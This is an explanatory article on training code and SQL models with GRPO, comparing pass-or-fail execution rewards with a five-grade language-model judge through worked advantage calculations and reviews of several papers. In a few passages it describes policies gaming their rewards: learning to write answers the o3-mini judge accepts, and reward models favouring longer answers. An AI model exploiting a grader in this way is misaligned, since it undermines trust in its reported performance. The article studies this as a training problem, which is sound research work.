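# Grading code with a language model as a training reward: five grades compared with pass or fail

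## Rewards for training language models to write code

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, a separate program or model scores the attempt, and an algorithm changes the first model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The score is called the reward. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's attempts, whereas training on examples needs existing solutions for the model to imitate. For code, the usual reward is binary, 1 if the program passes its tests (or, for a database query, if the query returns the right result) and 0 if it does not.

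A pass-or-fail reward gives 0 both to a program with one wrong character and to meaningless text. Two 2025 papers on generating database queries used a finer reward, in which a second language model read each query and gave it one of five grades, from "Very bad" to "Excellent". Whether five grades work better than pass or fail depends on how training turns rewards into changes in the model, and on which mistakes the grading model makes.

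### How a reward changes the model

The model being trained is called the policy. A round of training starts with a problem, such as "return the second-largest number in a list". The policy writes several programs to solve it, which differ because a language model picks each token (a piece of text) partly at random. Each program gets a reward. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that programs with higher rewards become more probable and the others less probable. In the next round, the adjusted policy writes programs for new problems.

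In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) adjusted the model 768 times per training run, each time using 64 problems with 16 programs per problem. That is nearly 800,000 programs per run, far too many for people to grade by hand, so the reward has to come from a machine.

The algorithm that researchers typically use for database queries, according to Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it for mathematics problems. An older algorithm, PPO, trains an additional model, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model and compares each answer with the policy's other answers to the same problem. Those answers form a group, and the comparison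 yields a number for each of them, the advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. The advantage is how many standard deviations an answer's reward lies above or below the group's average. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero. In the basic version, every token of an answer gets the same advantage, so the signal doesn't show which line contains the bug.

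Take four programs, of which one passes, with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The passing program lies 0.75 above it and each failing one 0.25 below. The squared distances average 0.1875, whose square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. The passing program therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about 1.73, and each failing program has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. (Some software divides by three instead of four when averaging the squares, which gives 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

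The advantages depend only on how the programs in a group compare with each other, so they would be the same if the passing program had earned 10 instead of 1. Rare successes also get more weight. A single pass among 16 programs has an advantage of about 3.87, compared with exactly 1 for each pass when half of them pass. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, because dividing by a small spread gives extra weight to problems that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

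If all four programs fail or all four pass, however, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then leaves the policy unchanged, and the computing time spent on it is wasted. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalizes drift from a reference copy, but neither provides the missing comparison between programs.

### Unit tests and query results

For ordinary programs, the binary reward comes from unit tests. A unit test runs the program on an input whose correct output is known and checks whether the program's output matches. For a program that finds the second-largest number, one test might input 3, 9, 4 and check that the output is 4. A program's pass rate is the share of the problem's tests that it passes, and the binary reward is 1 only when the pass rate is 1. A program that passes 19 of 20 tests has a pass rate of 0.95 and a binary reward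 of 0.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) implements a pass-or-fail reward in about two dozen lines of Python. The code saves the model's program and its tests in a temporary folder, runs the tests, and returns 1.0 if they all pass, or 0.0 if any fails or the run reaches three seconds. A real training run also needs an isolated environment, because nobody has read the program before it runs.

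Database queries need a little more explanation. SQL is the standard language for putting questions to a database that keeps its data in tables. Imagine that a school has this table, under the name "students":

| name | gender | year |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | F | 1 |
| Ben | M | 1 |
| Chloe | F | 2 |
| David | M | 3 |

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning an English question into a SQL query. For example, the question "How many female students are there?" becomes `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM students WHERE gender = 'F'`, which counts the rows of the table where the gender column holds an F. The database returns 2. The task is harder than this example suggests because real databases have many tables, and a query often has to join them by matching the rows of one with the rows of another.

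To score a query, the trainer needs a reference query known to be correct. Both queries run on the same database, and the reward is 1 if they return the same result and 0 otherwise. Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues show how coarse this reward is with the example of counting female students. A query that searches for 'Female' where the table has 'F' is otherwise correct, but it matches no students and scores 0, the same as a query the model made up entirely. A query that includes an unnecessary table of courses but still returns the right count scores 1.

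The definition of "the same result" also varies. *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (2026) compares row order only if the reference query sorts the rows, takes duplicate rows into account, ignores column order, and treats decimals as equal if they match to four places. The usual comparison on Spider and BIRD, two standard collections of questions with databases, is looser. According to *DualSQL* (2026), it first converts each result to a set of values, which removes duplicates.

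Applying the same check to a whole collection of questions gives execution accuracy, the share of generated queries whose result equals that of the reference query. Researchers normally use this measure to compare text-to-SQL systems, so a binary execution reward trains a policy directly on the measure later used to evaluate it. Unit tests and query results can both give the wrong grade (a test set that checks too little can pass a bad program), but both grades come from running the code.

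### Judges and trained reward models

A judge is a second language model that reads the code and gives it a grade or score without running it. The name for this practice, "LLM-as-a-judge", comes from work on chatbots. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed it for open-ended questions that no simple program could mark.

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe several forms that a judge's output can take. Three of them give a value to a single answer, which is what GRPO needs:

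- a yes or no, such as whether the query answers the question;
- a grade from a short ordered list, such as 1 to 5, or the five labels of the 2025 papers;
- a number on a continuous scale, such as 0 to 1 or 0 to 100.

Training needs a numerical reward, so a pass becomes 1 and a fail becomes 0, but with grades someone has to choose a value for each one. A judge can also compare two answers and pick the better one, but these comparisons must then be converted into a reward for each answer in a group. The judge's prompt may include a correct answer alongside the one being graded. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this for factual tasks where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. In text-to-SQL, this takes almost no extra work because the reference query already exists.

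The source of a reward and the number of values it can take are separate choices. A judge can return only yes or no, and execution can return more than two values. In *TRUST-SQL* (2026), for example, a query earns 1.0 for the right result, 0.2 if it runs but returns a wrong one, and 0 if it does not run. So when a five-grade judge does better than a binary execution reward, the gain could come from the grades, the judge, or both. Only an experiment that changes one at a time can separate their effects.

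Judges include prompted models and trained reward models. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model whose instructions contain the grading criteria. Anyone can change the criteria by editing a few sentences, but *JudgeStealer* (2026) points out that the verdicts can also shift with the wording of the instructions and with chance. A trained reward model learns its criteria from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Its developers train it until the better answer tends to get the higher score. It usually outputs only a number, with no explanation, and changing its criteria requires training it again.

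The pairs can come from tests instead of people. For AceCoder, one of the systems in the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), developers had a language model write tests, ran programs against them, and formed pairs from the pass rates. They then trained policies either on the resulting reward model or directly on binary test results. Generative reward models write out their reasons before giving a verdict, as a prompted judge can, but are specially trained to grade. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares all three kinds. A weakness found in a trained reward model may not appear in a prompted judge, so findings about one kind may not apply to another.

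Many developers use both tests and models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model with test cases for programming problems and a reward model for questions whose answers no fixed rule could check. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company preferred rules wherever possible because they resist manipulation.

### Sparse rewards and missing tests

Even if tests are the more dependable source of rewards, one complaint is that binary rewards are sparse, because so few programs earn a 1 on hard problems that most groups are all zeros. If each program has a chance p of passing, a group of N programs fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^N. *I-SDPO* (2026) works this out for groups of 16. With a 10 percent chance of success, about 18.5 percent of groups have no passing program; with 30 percent, only about 0.3 percent. At a 1 percent chance, the figure is about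 85 percent.

Real problem sets vary in difficulty, so more groups have identical rewards than the average solve rate suggests. Suppose the policy never solves half of the problems and solves the other half 20 percent of the time. The average is again 10 percent, but about 51 percent of the groups are all zeros. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports that in one training run on mathematics problems, with four answers to each, all four received the same reward in 69 percent of 800 recorded groups. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, adds that all-correct groups become more common as the policy improves, so the range of problems that still provide a training signal narrows from both ends. Some coding problems also go unsolved. Li and colleagues trained one policy on binary rewards and another on pass rates, and 774 of their 3,521 training problems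 were solved by neither policy.

An alternative to finer rewards is to discard uniform groups and sample others. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several methods that do this. They save effort, but a problem that the policy never solves still contributes nothing. A reward that ranks the failed programs provides a signal on such problems, but the signal is useful only if the ranking reflects how close each program is to being correct.

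The other complaint is that many tasks have no good tests to begin with. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, survey more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and find that the choice of reward largely follows from what the trainer can check:

| Task | What the trainer can check | Usual main reward |
|---|---|---|
| Write a program from a description | Tests are cheap to run | Test results |
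| Fix a reported issue in a large code base | Tests exist but are expensive to run | Test results, with cheaper signals in support |
| Complete a half-written file | The fragment often does not run | Closeness to the real continuation |
| Repair a security flaw | Few reliable checks | Similarity to a known fix, or a learned verifier |
| Describe code in plain language | Only a reference description | Overlap with that description |

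The lower rows show the difficulty, since a repair can share most of its text with the known fix and still leave the vulnerability in place, while a good repair may look quite different. A learned evaluator, such as a judge or reward model, can in principle assess more than the wording, and it can also grade qualities that tests don't measure, such as readability. Masud and colleagues found that execution rewards still dominate but that rewards based on preferences, their term for the verdicts of learned evaluators, are growing fastest. They advise building on execution wherever it is available and using the other signals to refine it.

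Text-to-SQL is near the top of that table. The training data normally include a reference query, and running a query usually takes little compute, so a lack of tests is a weak reason to add a judge, and sparse rewards are a stronger one. All three text-to-SQL systems in the survey reward the right result, and only one, Reasoning-SQL, also uses a judge. Its reward is a weighted sum of five terms: the judge's score, execution, valid syntax, the choice of the right tables and columns, and word overlap with the reference query.

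## The five-class judge reward for database queries

The judge in Reasoning-SQL scores each query on a continuous scale. In two papers by researchers at Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug company, the judge instead chooses one of five labels. Stoisser, Martell and Fauqueur (2025), in *Sparks of Tabular Reasoning via Text2SQL Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to write SQL and tested whether the training also helped them answer ordinary questions about tables. Stoisser, Martell and colleagues (2025), in *STRuCT-LLM*, added training in Cypher, a query language for graph databases, which store items and the links between them.

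Both groups wanted a reward that distinguished nearly correct queries from useless ones. The judge in both papers is o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, which grades each query by comparing it with the reference query.

### The five labels

The judge's prompt contains a one-line definition of each label. The wording differs a little between the papers:

| Label | *Sparks* | *STRuCT-LLM* |
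|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Perfect, and matches the reference query | Perfect match with the reference query |
| Good | Has a grammar mistake | Has only grammar mistakes |
| Above average | Mostly correct, but gets a logical step wrong | Mostly correct, with one logical error |
| Bad | More than one mistake | Several mistakes |
| Very bad | No query, or one that varies significantly from the reference | No query, or one significantly different from the reference |

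"Grammar" here means SQL's syntax rules. A query with a missing bracket or a misspelled keyword breaks them, and the database can't run it. So the binary reward would normally be 1 only for an Excellent query, and the other four labels distinguish between queries that would all get 0.

*Sparks* and *STRuCT-LLM* label some queries differently. A query with two missing brackets is Bad in *Sparks* because it has more than one mistake, but Good in *STRuCT-LLM* because it has only grammar mistakes. The main text of *Sparks* also lists a sixth label, "Average", that is missing from the prompt.

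The scale comes from work on mathematics. In *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) collected 869,659 mathematics problems and had a language model translate them into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Many translations were too simple to be useful, so the model also rated each one excellent, good, above average, fair or poor, and the researchers discarded the fair and poor ones. They checked ratings by hand and found that the model's ratings closely matched human judgment. "Above average" was the middle grade in this scale too, which probably explains its odd place between Bad and Good in the SQL version.

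A filter needs much less precision than a reward. Xin and colleagues used a single cut-off, so confusing excellent with good did not affect which problem statements they kept. In GRPO, any difference in grade between two answers can change their advantages, so every boundary on the scale matters. The ratings in *DeepSeek-Prover* also measured the quality of problem statements, so their agreement with human judgment is weak evidence that a model can grade SQL.

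The SQL judge's prompt contains the definitions, the reference query and a list of queries to grade. It does not include the user's question or the schema, which describes the database's tables and columns, so the judge has to infer from the reference query alone what the user wanted to know.

The judge also grades several queries in one prompt. The policy writes eight candidates per question in *Sparks* and six in *STRuCT-LLM*, so grading them together reduces the number of calls to o3-mini. It may also make the grades easier to compare, because a judge that applies the definitions strictly in one call probably does so for every query on the list. This consistency matters because GRPO uses only the differences within a group. But a mediocre query may look better next to bad ones, and the order of the list may affect the grades. Regrading the same queries in different lists would show how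 large these effects are, but neither paper reports doing this.

### Five answers to one question

Suppose a shop's database has separate tables for customers and orders, and a user asks how many different French customers ordered in 2024. Forty French customers did, placing 65 orders in total. Here are the reference query and four candidates from the policy. A fifth candidate, E, is a paragraph of explanation with no query.

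```sql
-- Reference
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT c.id)
FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id
WHERE c.country = 'France' AND o.year = 2024

-- A
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM customers
WHERE country = 'France'
AND id IN (SELECT customer_id FROM orders WHERE year = 2024)

-- B
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT c.id
FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id
WHERE c.country = 'France' AND o.year = 2024

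-- C
SELECT COUNT(c.id)
FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id
WHERE c.country = 'France' AND o.year = 2024

-- D
SELECT COUNT(c.id)
FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id
WHERE c.country = 'FR'
```

The letters c and o are short names for the two tables. The JOIN produces one row per order, so a customer with three orders appears three times, and DISTINCT makes the query count that customer once. Candidate A avoids the duplicates by checking each customer once for an order from 2024.

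| Candidate | What is different | Grade by the definitions | Result | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct, but written another way | Excellent, or much lower | 40 | 1 |
| B | A bracket is missing | Good | Error message | 0 |
| C | DISTINCT is missing | Above average | 65 | 0 |
| D | DISTINCT and the year are missing, and the table has "France", not "FR" | Bad | 0 | 0 |
| E | There is no query | Very bad | None | 0 |

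These grades follow from a literal reading of the definitions, and o3-mini might give others.

B gets a better grade than C, even though B can't run and C runs and returns a number. An execution reward can rank them the other way around. For example, TRUST-SQL's reward would give C 0.2 for running and B nothing.

There is a good case for putting B first, though. It is one keystroke from correct: it uses the right tables, joins them properly, applies both conditions and includes DISTINCT. If training makes B more likely, nearly all the tokens it reinforces are ones the policy should write. B is also safer for the user, who gets an error message, whereas C returns 65, which looks like a good answer.

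That last point raises a problem for the rest of the scale. If the grades reflected the harm a query could do, C might come last, because most people would be suspicious of D's answer of 0 French customers. The definitions instead measure roughly how much repair a query needs. That is reasonable for training a policy that still makes many mistakes, but a query being easy to fix doesn't help a user who sees only the number 65.

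The size of the error in the result doesn't affect the grade either. C would return 41 if only one of the 40 customers had ordered twice, and 4,000 if each had ordered 100 times. It would be graded Above average in both cases, because the judge compares the text of the queries, not their results. A query with the wrong country would also be graded Above average, because it too contains one logical error.

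Candidate A is correct and gets full marks from execution, but its grade depends on what it means to "match" the reference, as an Excellent query must. If matching means having the same meaning, A is Excellent. If it means having the same wording, A has no grammar mistake or logical error, so the only grade left that fits is Very bad, which covers queries that vary significantly from the reference as well as cases where there is no query at all.

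A capable judge may well choose the generous reading, but without the schema it can't be sure that query A is right. Query A counts rows in the customer table, which gives the same number as the reference only if each customer has exactly one row. The schema would normally show whether that is true.

Stoisser and colleagues note that differently written queries can return the same result, and give this as a reason for rewarding a query's structure as well as its wording. They used a more forgiving prompt for evaluation. It includes the schema, and the judge only decides whether the query is correct, ignoring differences in capitalization.

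### The other rewards and their weights

The judge's grade was only one part of the reward in each paper. The other parts could in principle have offset a low grade on candidate A, but like the judge, they compare a query with the reference instead of running it.

Both papers use string matching, which finds the longest unbroken run of characters that the two queries share and divides its length by their total length. If the shared run counts once for each query, so that identical queries score 1, candidate C scores about 0.86, B 0.79 and A 0.19. The wrong query with the believable answer scores more than four times as high as A, the correct one.

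Both papers also compare SQL queries one component at a time (SELECT, WHERE and so on). The score is F1, which combines the share of the candidate's components that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's components that appear in the candidate. A would lose credit here too, since its SELECT is different and it has no JOIN. For Cypher, *STRuCT-LLM* instead represents the items and links each query looks for as a small graph, and the reward falls with the number of changes needed to turn one graph into the other.

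*Sparks* has a fourth reward with the misleading name "execution-based reward". For this one, o3-mini counts how many changes a query needs, and the reward is

R = 1 / (x + 1)

where x is the number of changes. A query that needs no changes gets 1, one change gives 0.5, and three give 0.25. B needs a bracket and C needs a word, so both would get 0.5. The instructions are ambiguous about A. They begin by asking for the number of changes that would make the query correct, which for A is zero, and go on to ask for the number that would turn it into the reference query, which is large.

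An appendix to *Sparks* mentions "execution-guided rewards computed via SQLite", a common database program, but none of the four rewards the paper defines involves running a query. *STRuCT-LLM* has no execution reward for SQL either. Yet both papers use SQL questions from BIRD for reinforcement learning, and BIRD includes databases, so an execution reward was possible.

Stoisser and colleagues added up their three rewards with an untuned weight of 1 each. *Sparks* gives no weights. Neither paper gives the number that each label is worth, so readers can tell little about the judge's influence even when the weights are equal. The judge counts about as much as string matching if the labels run from 0 for Very bad to 1 for Excellent, but it can outweigh the other two rewards together if they run from 0 to 4. The spacing between labels also matters, because it determines whether the step from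 Bad to Above average is worth as much as the step from Good to Excellent.

### Training results

The policies in *Sparks* were two Qwen2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and a compressed LLaMA model with 8 billion. They first learned by imitation from 3,174 worked solutions that o3-mini had written and a second model had checked. GRPO then trained them on BIRD with all four rewards. This second stage raised execution accuracy on BIRD for every policy:

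| Policy | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 8B | 9.1% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 23.5% | 27.2% |

These scores came from running the queries, so the rewards improved the policies in a way that can be checked against a database. Each policy's score on Clinton, a collection of 26 text-to-SQL datasets, rose by less than one point. The researchers used o3-mini to grade the Clinton queries because they didn't have full access to the databases.

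Stoisser and colleagues trained the two smaller policies with different combinations of rewards and reported results for the best single reward (string matching), the best pair (string matching with the five-class judge) and all four together. The table shows execution accuracy on BIRD and the share of exactly correct answers on CRT-QA, a set of difficult questions about tables. The policy answers the CRT-QA questions directly, without writing SQL.

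| Rewards | BIRD, LLaMA 8B | BIRD, Qwen2.5 7B | CRT-QA, LLaMA 8B | CRT-QA, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 11.5% | 19.6% | 57.8% | 53.9% |
| String matching and judge | 12.1% | 20.0% | 56.9% | 53.2% |
| All four | 14.2% | 23.1% | 58.1% | 54.0% |

Adding the judge to string matching raised the BIRD score by about half a point and slightly lowered the CRT-QA score. The paper reports no repeated runs, so differences this small could be chance. The larger gains on BIRD came with the remaining two rewards, the edit count and the comparison of components. The judge alone did worse than string matching, but the paper doesn't give the scores.

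The spring 2025 preprint of *Sparks* reports somewhat better results for the judge. In that version, o3-mini marked all the final answers as well as giving the training rewards. Adding the judge to string matching raised the CRT-QA score by 3.1 points for LLaMA and 0.7 for Qwen. The published version scored these answers by exact match with the known answers instead, and both gains became small losses. This is what one would expect if the judge's rewards had partly taught the policies to write answers that o3-mini accepts. It isn't proof, because other scores also changed between the versions, including some that o3-mini marked both times.

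For all nine models and training stages that appear in both versions, the BIRD scores from o3-mini in the preprint are between 1.7 and 9.6 points lower than the execution scores in the published version. Qwen2.5 7B after GRPO, for example, scored 15.5 percent according to o3-mini and 23.1 percent by execution. This gap is consistent with o3-mini rejecting correct queries like candidate A because they differed from the reference, but the published version also specifies a smaller set of BIRD questions, which could explain some of it. Stoisser and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint that o3-mini was no substitute for running the queries.

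*STRuCT-LLM* relies more on execution. It runs the queries to score BIRD, Spider, and EHRSQL (a set of questions about hospital records). OpenAI's o4-mini judged only one other benchmark, which has the same questions in several query languages. The largest policy, QwQ-32B, improved from 69.8 to 79.2 percent on Spider after training on both SQL and Cypher. That gain includes the effect of learning from worked solutions, which again came before GRPO.

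The best evidence about the judge is a set of smaller experiments in the same paper. Stoisser and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters several times, leaving out one of the three rewards each time. These are the execution accuracies:

| Rewards | BIRD, trained on SQL | Spider, trained on SQL | BIRD, trained on SQL and Cypher | Spider, trained on SQL and Cypher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
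| All three | 11.3% | 49.5% | 12.0% | 51.2% |
| Without the judge | 10.7% | 47.5% | 9.5% | 49.3% |
| Without string matching | 9.5% | 46.2% | 9.8% | 48.1% |
| Without the structural reward | 10.5% | 46.7% | 9.3% | 48.9% |
| Before training | 9.0% | 44.7% | 9.0% | 44.7% |

Leaving out the judge lowered all four scores, by 0.6 to 2.5 points. For three of the four, leaving out any other reward lowered the score more. The experiments cover three choices of training data (SQL, Cypher or both) and seven benchmarks, which makes 21 comparisons between policies trained with and without the judge. The policy trained with the judge did better in 19 of them, worse in one, and equally well in one.

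The 21 comparisons come from only three pairs of training runs, and a lucky run would do better on several benchmarks at once, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent comparisons would be. The paper gives standard deviations of 3.1 to 3.6 points for the Spider scores in the table, from five samples of 200 questions each. With accuracy near 50 percent, the choice of questions alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. So the reported spread mostly reflects which questions were sampled, and doesn't show how much the scores would change if someone repeated the training. Still, the direction is consistent enough that the judge probably helped a little.

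These experiments compare having a judge with not having one, so they don't test whether five grades work better than two. A simple "correct" or "wrong" from o3-mini might have worked equally well. Neither paper compares the grades with a continuous score, although Stoisser and colleagues suggest that grades make the judge's verdicts more consistent.

The missing experiment would not have been hard to set up. One policy would train on the five grades, and another on the same judge's grades with Excellent counted as 1 and everything else as 0. A third policy, trained on binary execution results, would show whether the judge was needed. Stoisser and colleagues even had a prompt for binary verdicts, which they used to check the worked solutions. A later version of *STRuCT-LLM*, for the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports 17 percent fewer logical errors on realistic, messy questions than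 with models that had only learned from examples, but this does not compare five grades with pass or fail.

### MiniMax's five grades for answers outside coding

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report by the Chinese AI company MiniMax on training a large reasoning model, describes a five-grade reward used for a different purpose. The grades applied to science and factual questions that have a known answer but several correct ways to write it. A program that compares text might reject "one half" when the known answer is 0.5, so MiniMax trained a generative reward model to grade how well the policy's answer agrees with the known one. This scale is meant to account for different wordings that mean the same thing, whereas the SQL definitions leave it unclear whether candidate A should get the top grade or the bottom one.

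For code, MiniMax rewarded its policy for writing programs that passed tests instead of using these grades. When a programming problem had no tests, the company had a language model write some. This still relies on a model's judgment, but a person can find and correct the model's mistakes in the tests before training begins.

MiniMax also measured its judge's accuracy, which neither Novo Nordisk paper reports doing. It compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on a set of answers, including many that simple checkers had misgraded. It also had the judge pick the best of several answers to a question, and compared how often the pick was correct with how often at least one of the answers was correct.

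These checks did not prevent problems during training. MiniMax found that its generative reward models scored longer answers higher even when they were no better, and that fixes made in advance often failed once reinforcement learning began. So the company tracked the policy's answer length throughout training and recalibrated the judge whenever answers grew longer without solving more tasks.

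## What five grades change in the training signal

How much five grades add to the training signal depends on which queries appear in a group together, and on the number that each label is worth. The Novo Nordisk papers leave those numbers out, so suppose that they rise in equal steps from 0 to 1, the spacing that Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, use for a five-class score of their own. The five answers to the question about French customers then earn these rewards:

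| Query | Fault | Grade | Graded reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Excellent | 1 | 1 |
| B | A missing bracket, so it can't run | Good | 0.75 | 0 |
| C | Counts orders instead of customers and returns 65, not 40 | Above average | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | Several mistakes | Bad | 0.25 | 0 |
| E | No query | Very bad | 0 | 0 |

### Four wrong queries

If the policy writes B, C, D and E, every binary reward is 0 and the group teaches it nothing. The graded rewards have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.28, which gives these advantages:

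| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Graded reward | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

With grades, learning can start before the policy has solved the problem. Training most strongly favours B, the query with a syntax error, and also makes C more likely, although C returns a wrong number.

Making the partial credit smaller would not weaken this update. If B, C, D and E earned 0.075, 0.05, 0.025 and 0, the differences between rewards and their standard deviation would shrink by the same factor, so the advantages would stay the same. In a group of one B and three E's, the B gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as a lone correct query gets under a binary reward, so GRPO reinforces the best of four failures as strongly as it would a real solution.

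Learning can stall again later. Once the policy writes B every time, all four rewards are 0.75 and all four advantages are zero. But if a correct query turns up beside three copies of B, its advantage is 1.73 and each B's is −0.58. These are the same advantages a binary reward would give, so partial credit doesn't weaken the pull towards the correct answer in that group.

Both Novo Nordisk papers also reward string matching, which gives almost every query a slightly different score, so their policies did not depend on the judge to separate failed queries. The *Sparks* preprint attributes the success of string matching as a single reward to its continuous scores, which help early learning, but reports that relying on it alone can hurt later on. In these experiments, the judge therefore mainly changed how the queries were ranked. If the only other reward were pass or fail, the judge would also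 break ties.

### A correct query among wrong ones

Now suppose that the policy writes A, two copies of C, and E:

| | A | C | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Graded reward | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The graded reward still encourages the correct query most, but by a smaller margin. The signal for C changes more. A binary reward discourages C as much as an answer with no query, while the graded reward neither encourages nor discourages it, because its grade of 0.5 happens to equal the group's average.

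With a binary reward, a wrong query can never have a positive advantage, because its reward of 0 can't be above the mean. With five grades, it can have a positive or negative advantage, depending on the other answers in the group. Replacing one of the two Cs with another E would give the remaining C an advantage of 0.30, while replacing it with another A would change that advantage to −0.30.

Rewarding a C can help early in training, when most answers are poor and a C is better than average. As the policy improves, the average rises above a C, and training starts to discourage it. The risk is that the policy gets into the habit of writing C answers in the meantime, particularly on questions where it rarely finds the correct query and the average stays low. Deciding whether the early help is worth that risk requires experiments that measure final correctness.

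### Grades in the wrong order

These calculations assume that the judge applies the definitions correctly. Suppose the policy writes A, C, D and E, and the judge makes two mistakes. It grades A as Very bad because A looks nothing like the reference query, and it grades C as Excellent because it overlooks the missing DISTINCT. It grades D and E correctly.

| | A | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
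| Binary reward from execution | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Graded reward with two errors | −0.76 | 1.68 | −0.15 | −0.76 |
| Graded reward with only A misgraded | −0.90 | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 |

Because of the judge's two errors, training discourages the only correct query exactly as much as the answer with no query. It encourages C almost as much as it would have encouraged A if the answers had been graded by execution.

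The last row shows that the error on A causes most of the harm. Even if the judge correctly grades C as Above average, C becomes the best-graded query in the group once A drops to the bottom, and dividing by the standard deviation turns that lead into a large advantage. If the judge misgrades only C, A and C both get 0.98, so training encourages the right query and the wrong one equally.

Some grading errors can also be harmless. If the judge grades every query one step too high, B, C, D and E earn 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, but their advantages don't change, because only differences within the group count. This leniency changes advantages only when the group includes a query that is already Excellent and can't rise. In the group with A, two Cs and E, A stays at Excellent while C rises to Good and E to Bad, so the advantage of C goes from 0 to 0.23. Readers can therefore learn little about a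 judge's effect on training from its overall accuracy unless they also know whether its errors change the order or spacing of queries for the same question.

### From labels to numbers

The labels put queries in order, but they don't say how far apart the queries are. Someone has to decide whether "Above average" is worth half as much as "Excellent", and that decision can reverse the direction of training. These are the advantages in the group with A, two Cs and E for different values of the middle grade:

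| Value of "Above average" | A | Each C | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 0.25 | 1.67 | −0.33 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 0.6 | 1.26 | 0.14 | −1.54 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.33 | −1.67 |

The judge's verdicts are the same in every row. Training discourages C, the query that counts orders instead of customers, when "Above average" is worth less than 0.5, and encourages it when that grade is worth more. A trainer could easily arrive at 0.6 by accident, by counting the stray "Average" label in *Sparks* and spacing the six labels equally. A label that the judge never uses would then turn a neutral signal for C into a positive one.

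A trainer may want to make sure that no wrong query gains from a group that contains a correct one. The hardest case is a group of N answers with one correct query worth 1, one wrong query worth m, and nothing but zeros otherwise. The mean is (1 + m)/N, and m stays at or below it only if

m ≤ 1/(N − 1)

The limit is 0.2 for the groups of six in *STRuCT-LLM* and about 0.14 for the groups of eight in *Sparks*. With equal steps between grades, even "Bad" earns more than either limit. TRUST-SQL gives 0.2 to a query that runs but returns the wrong result, which is within the limit for groups of up to six. Keeping partial credit this low does no harm in groups where every query is wrong, because small values work just as well as large ones there.

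The numbers assigned to the grades also matter when the trainer adds the grade to other rewards. *STRuCT-LLM* gives the judge's grade and the string-matching score equal weight. With grades from 0 to 1, the correct query A earns 1 + 0.19 = 1.19 from the two together, and the wrong query C earns 0.5 + 0.86 = 1.36. C earns more even though the judge graded both correctly, and the structural reward would widen the gap. With grades from 0 to 4, A earns 4.19 and C earns 2.86.

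People who train reward models on human preferences have the same difficulty. Their annotators compare two answers and may call one "slightly better" or "significantly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers turn such labels into numbers. Llama 2's developers tried requiring gaps of 3, 2, 1 and 0 between the scores of the two answers, and HelpSteer2's developers multiplied the training loss by 3, 2 or 1. Others treat the labels as probabilities such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. The paper calls all of these methods ad hoc because their numbers aren't derived from any account of how people choose labels, and developers have to retune them whenever the labels change.

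Their alternative is to learn the spacing from data with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It assumes that a continuous quantity lies behind the labels and that each label covers one stretch of it. The probability of label k or lower is

P(label ≤ k) = σ(ζ_k − s)

where s is the difference in reward between the two answers, ζ_k is the upper boundary of label k, and σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the boundaries along with the reward model, so one label can turn out to cover a wide range and the next a narrow one. On new comparisons, the resulting models predicted the annotator's label to within one level about 85 percent of the time.

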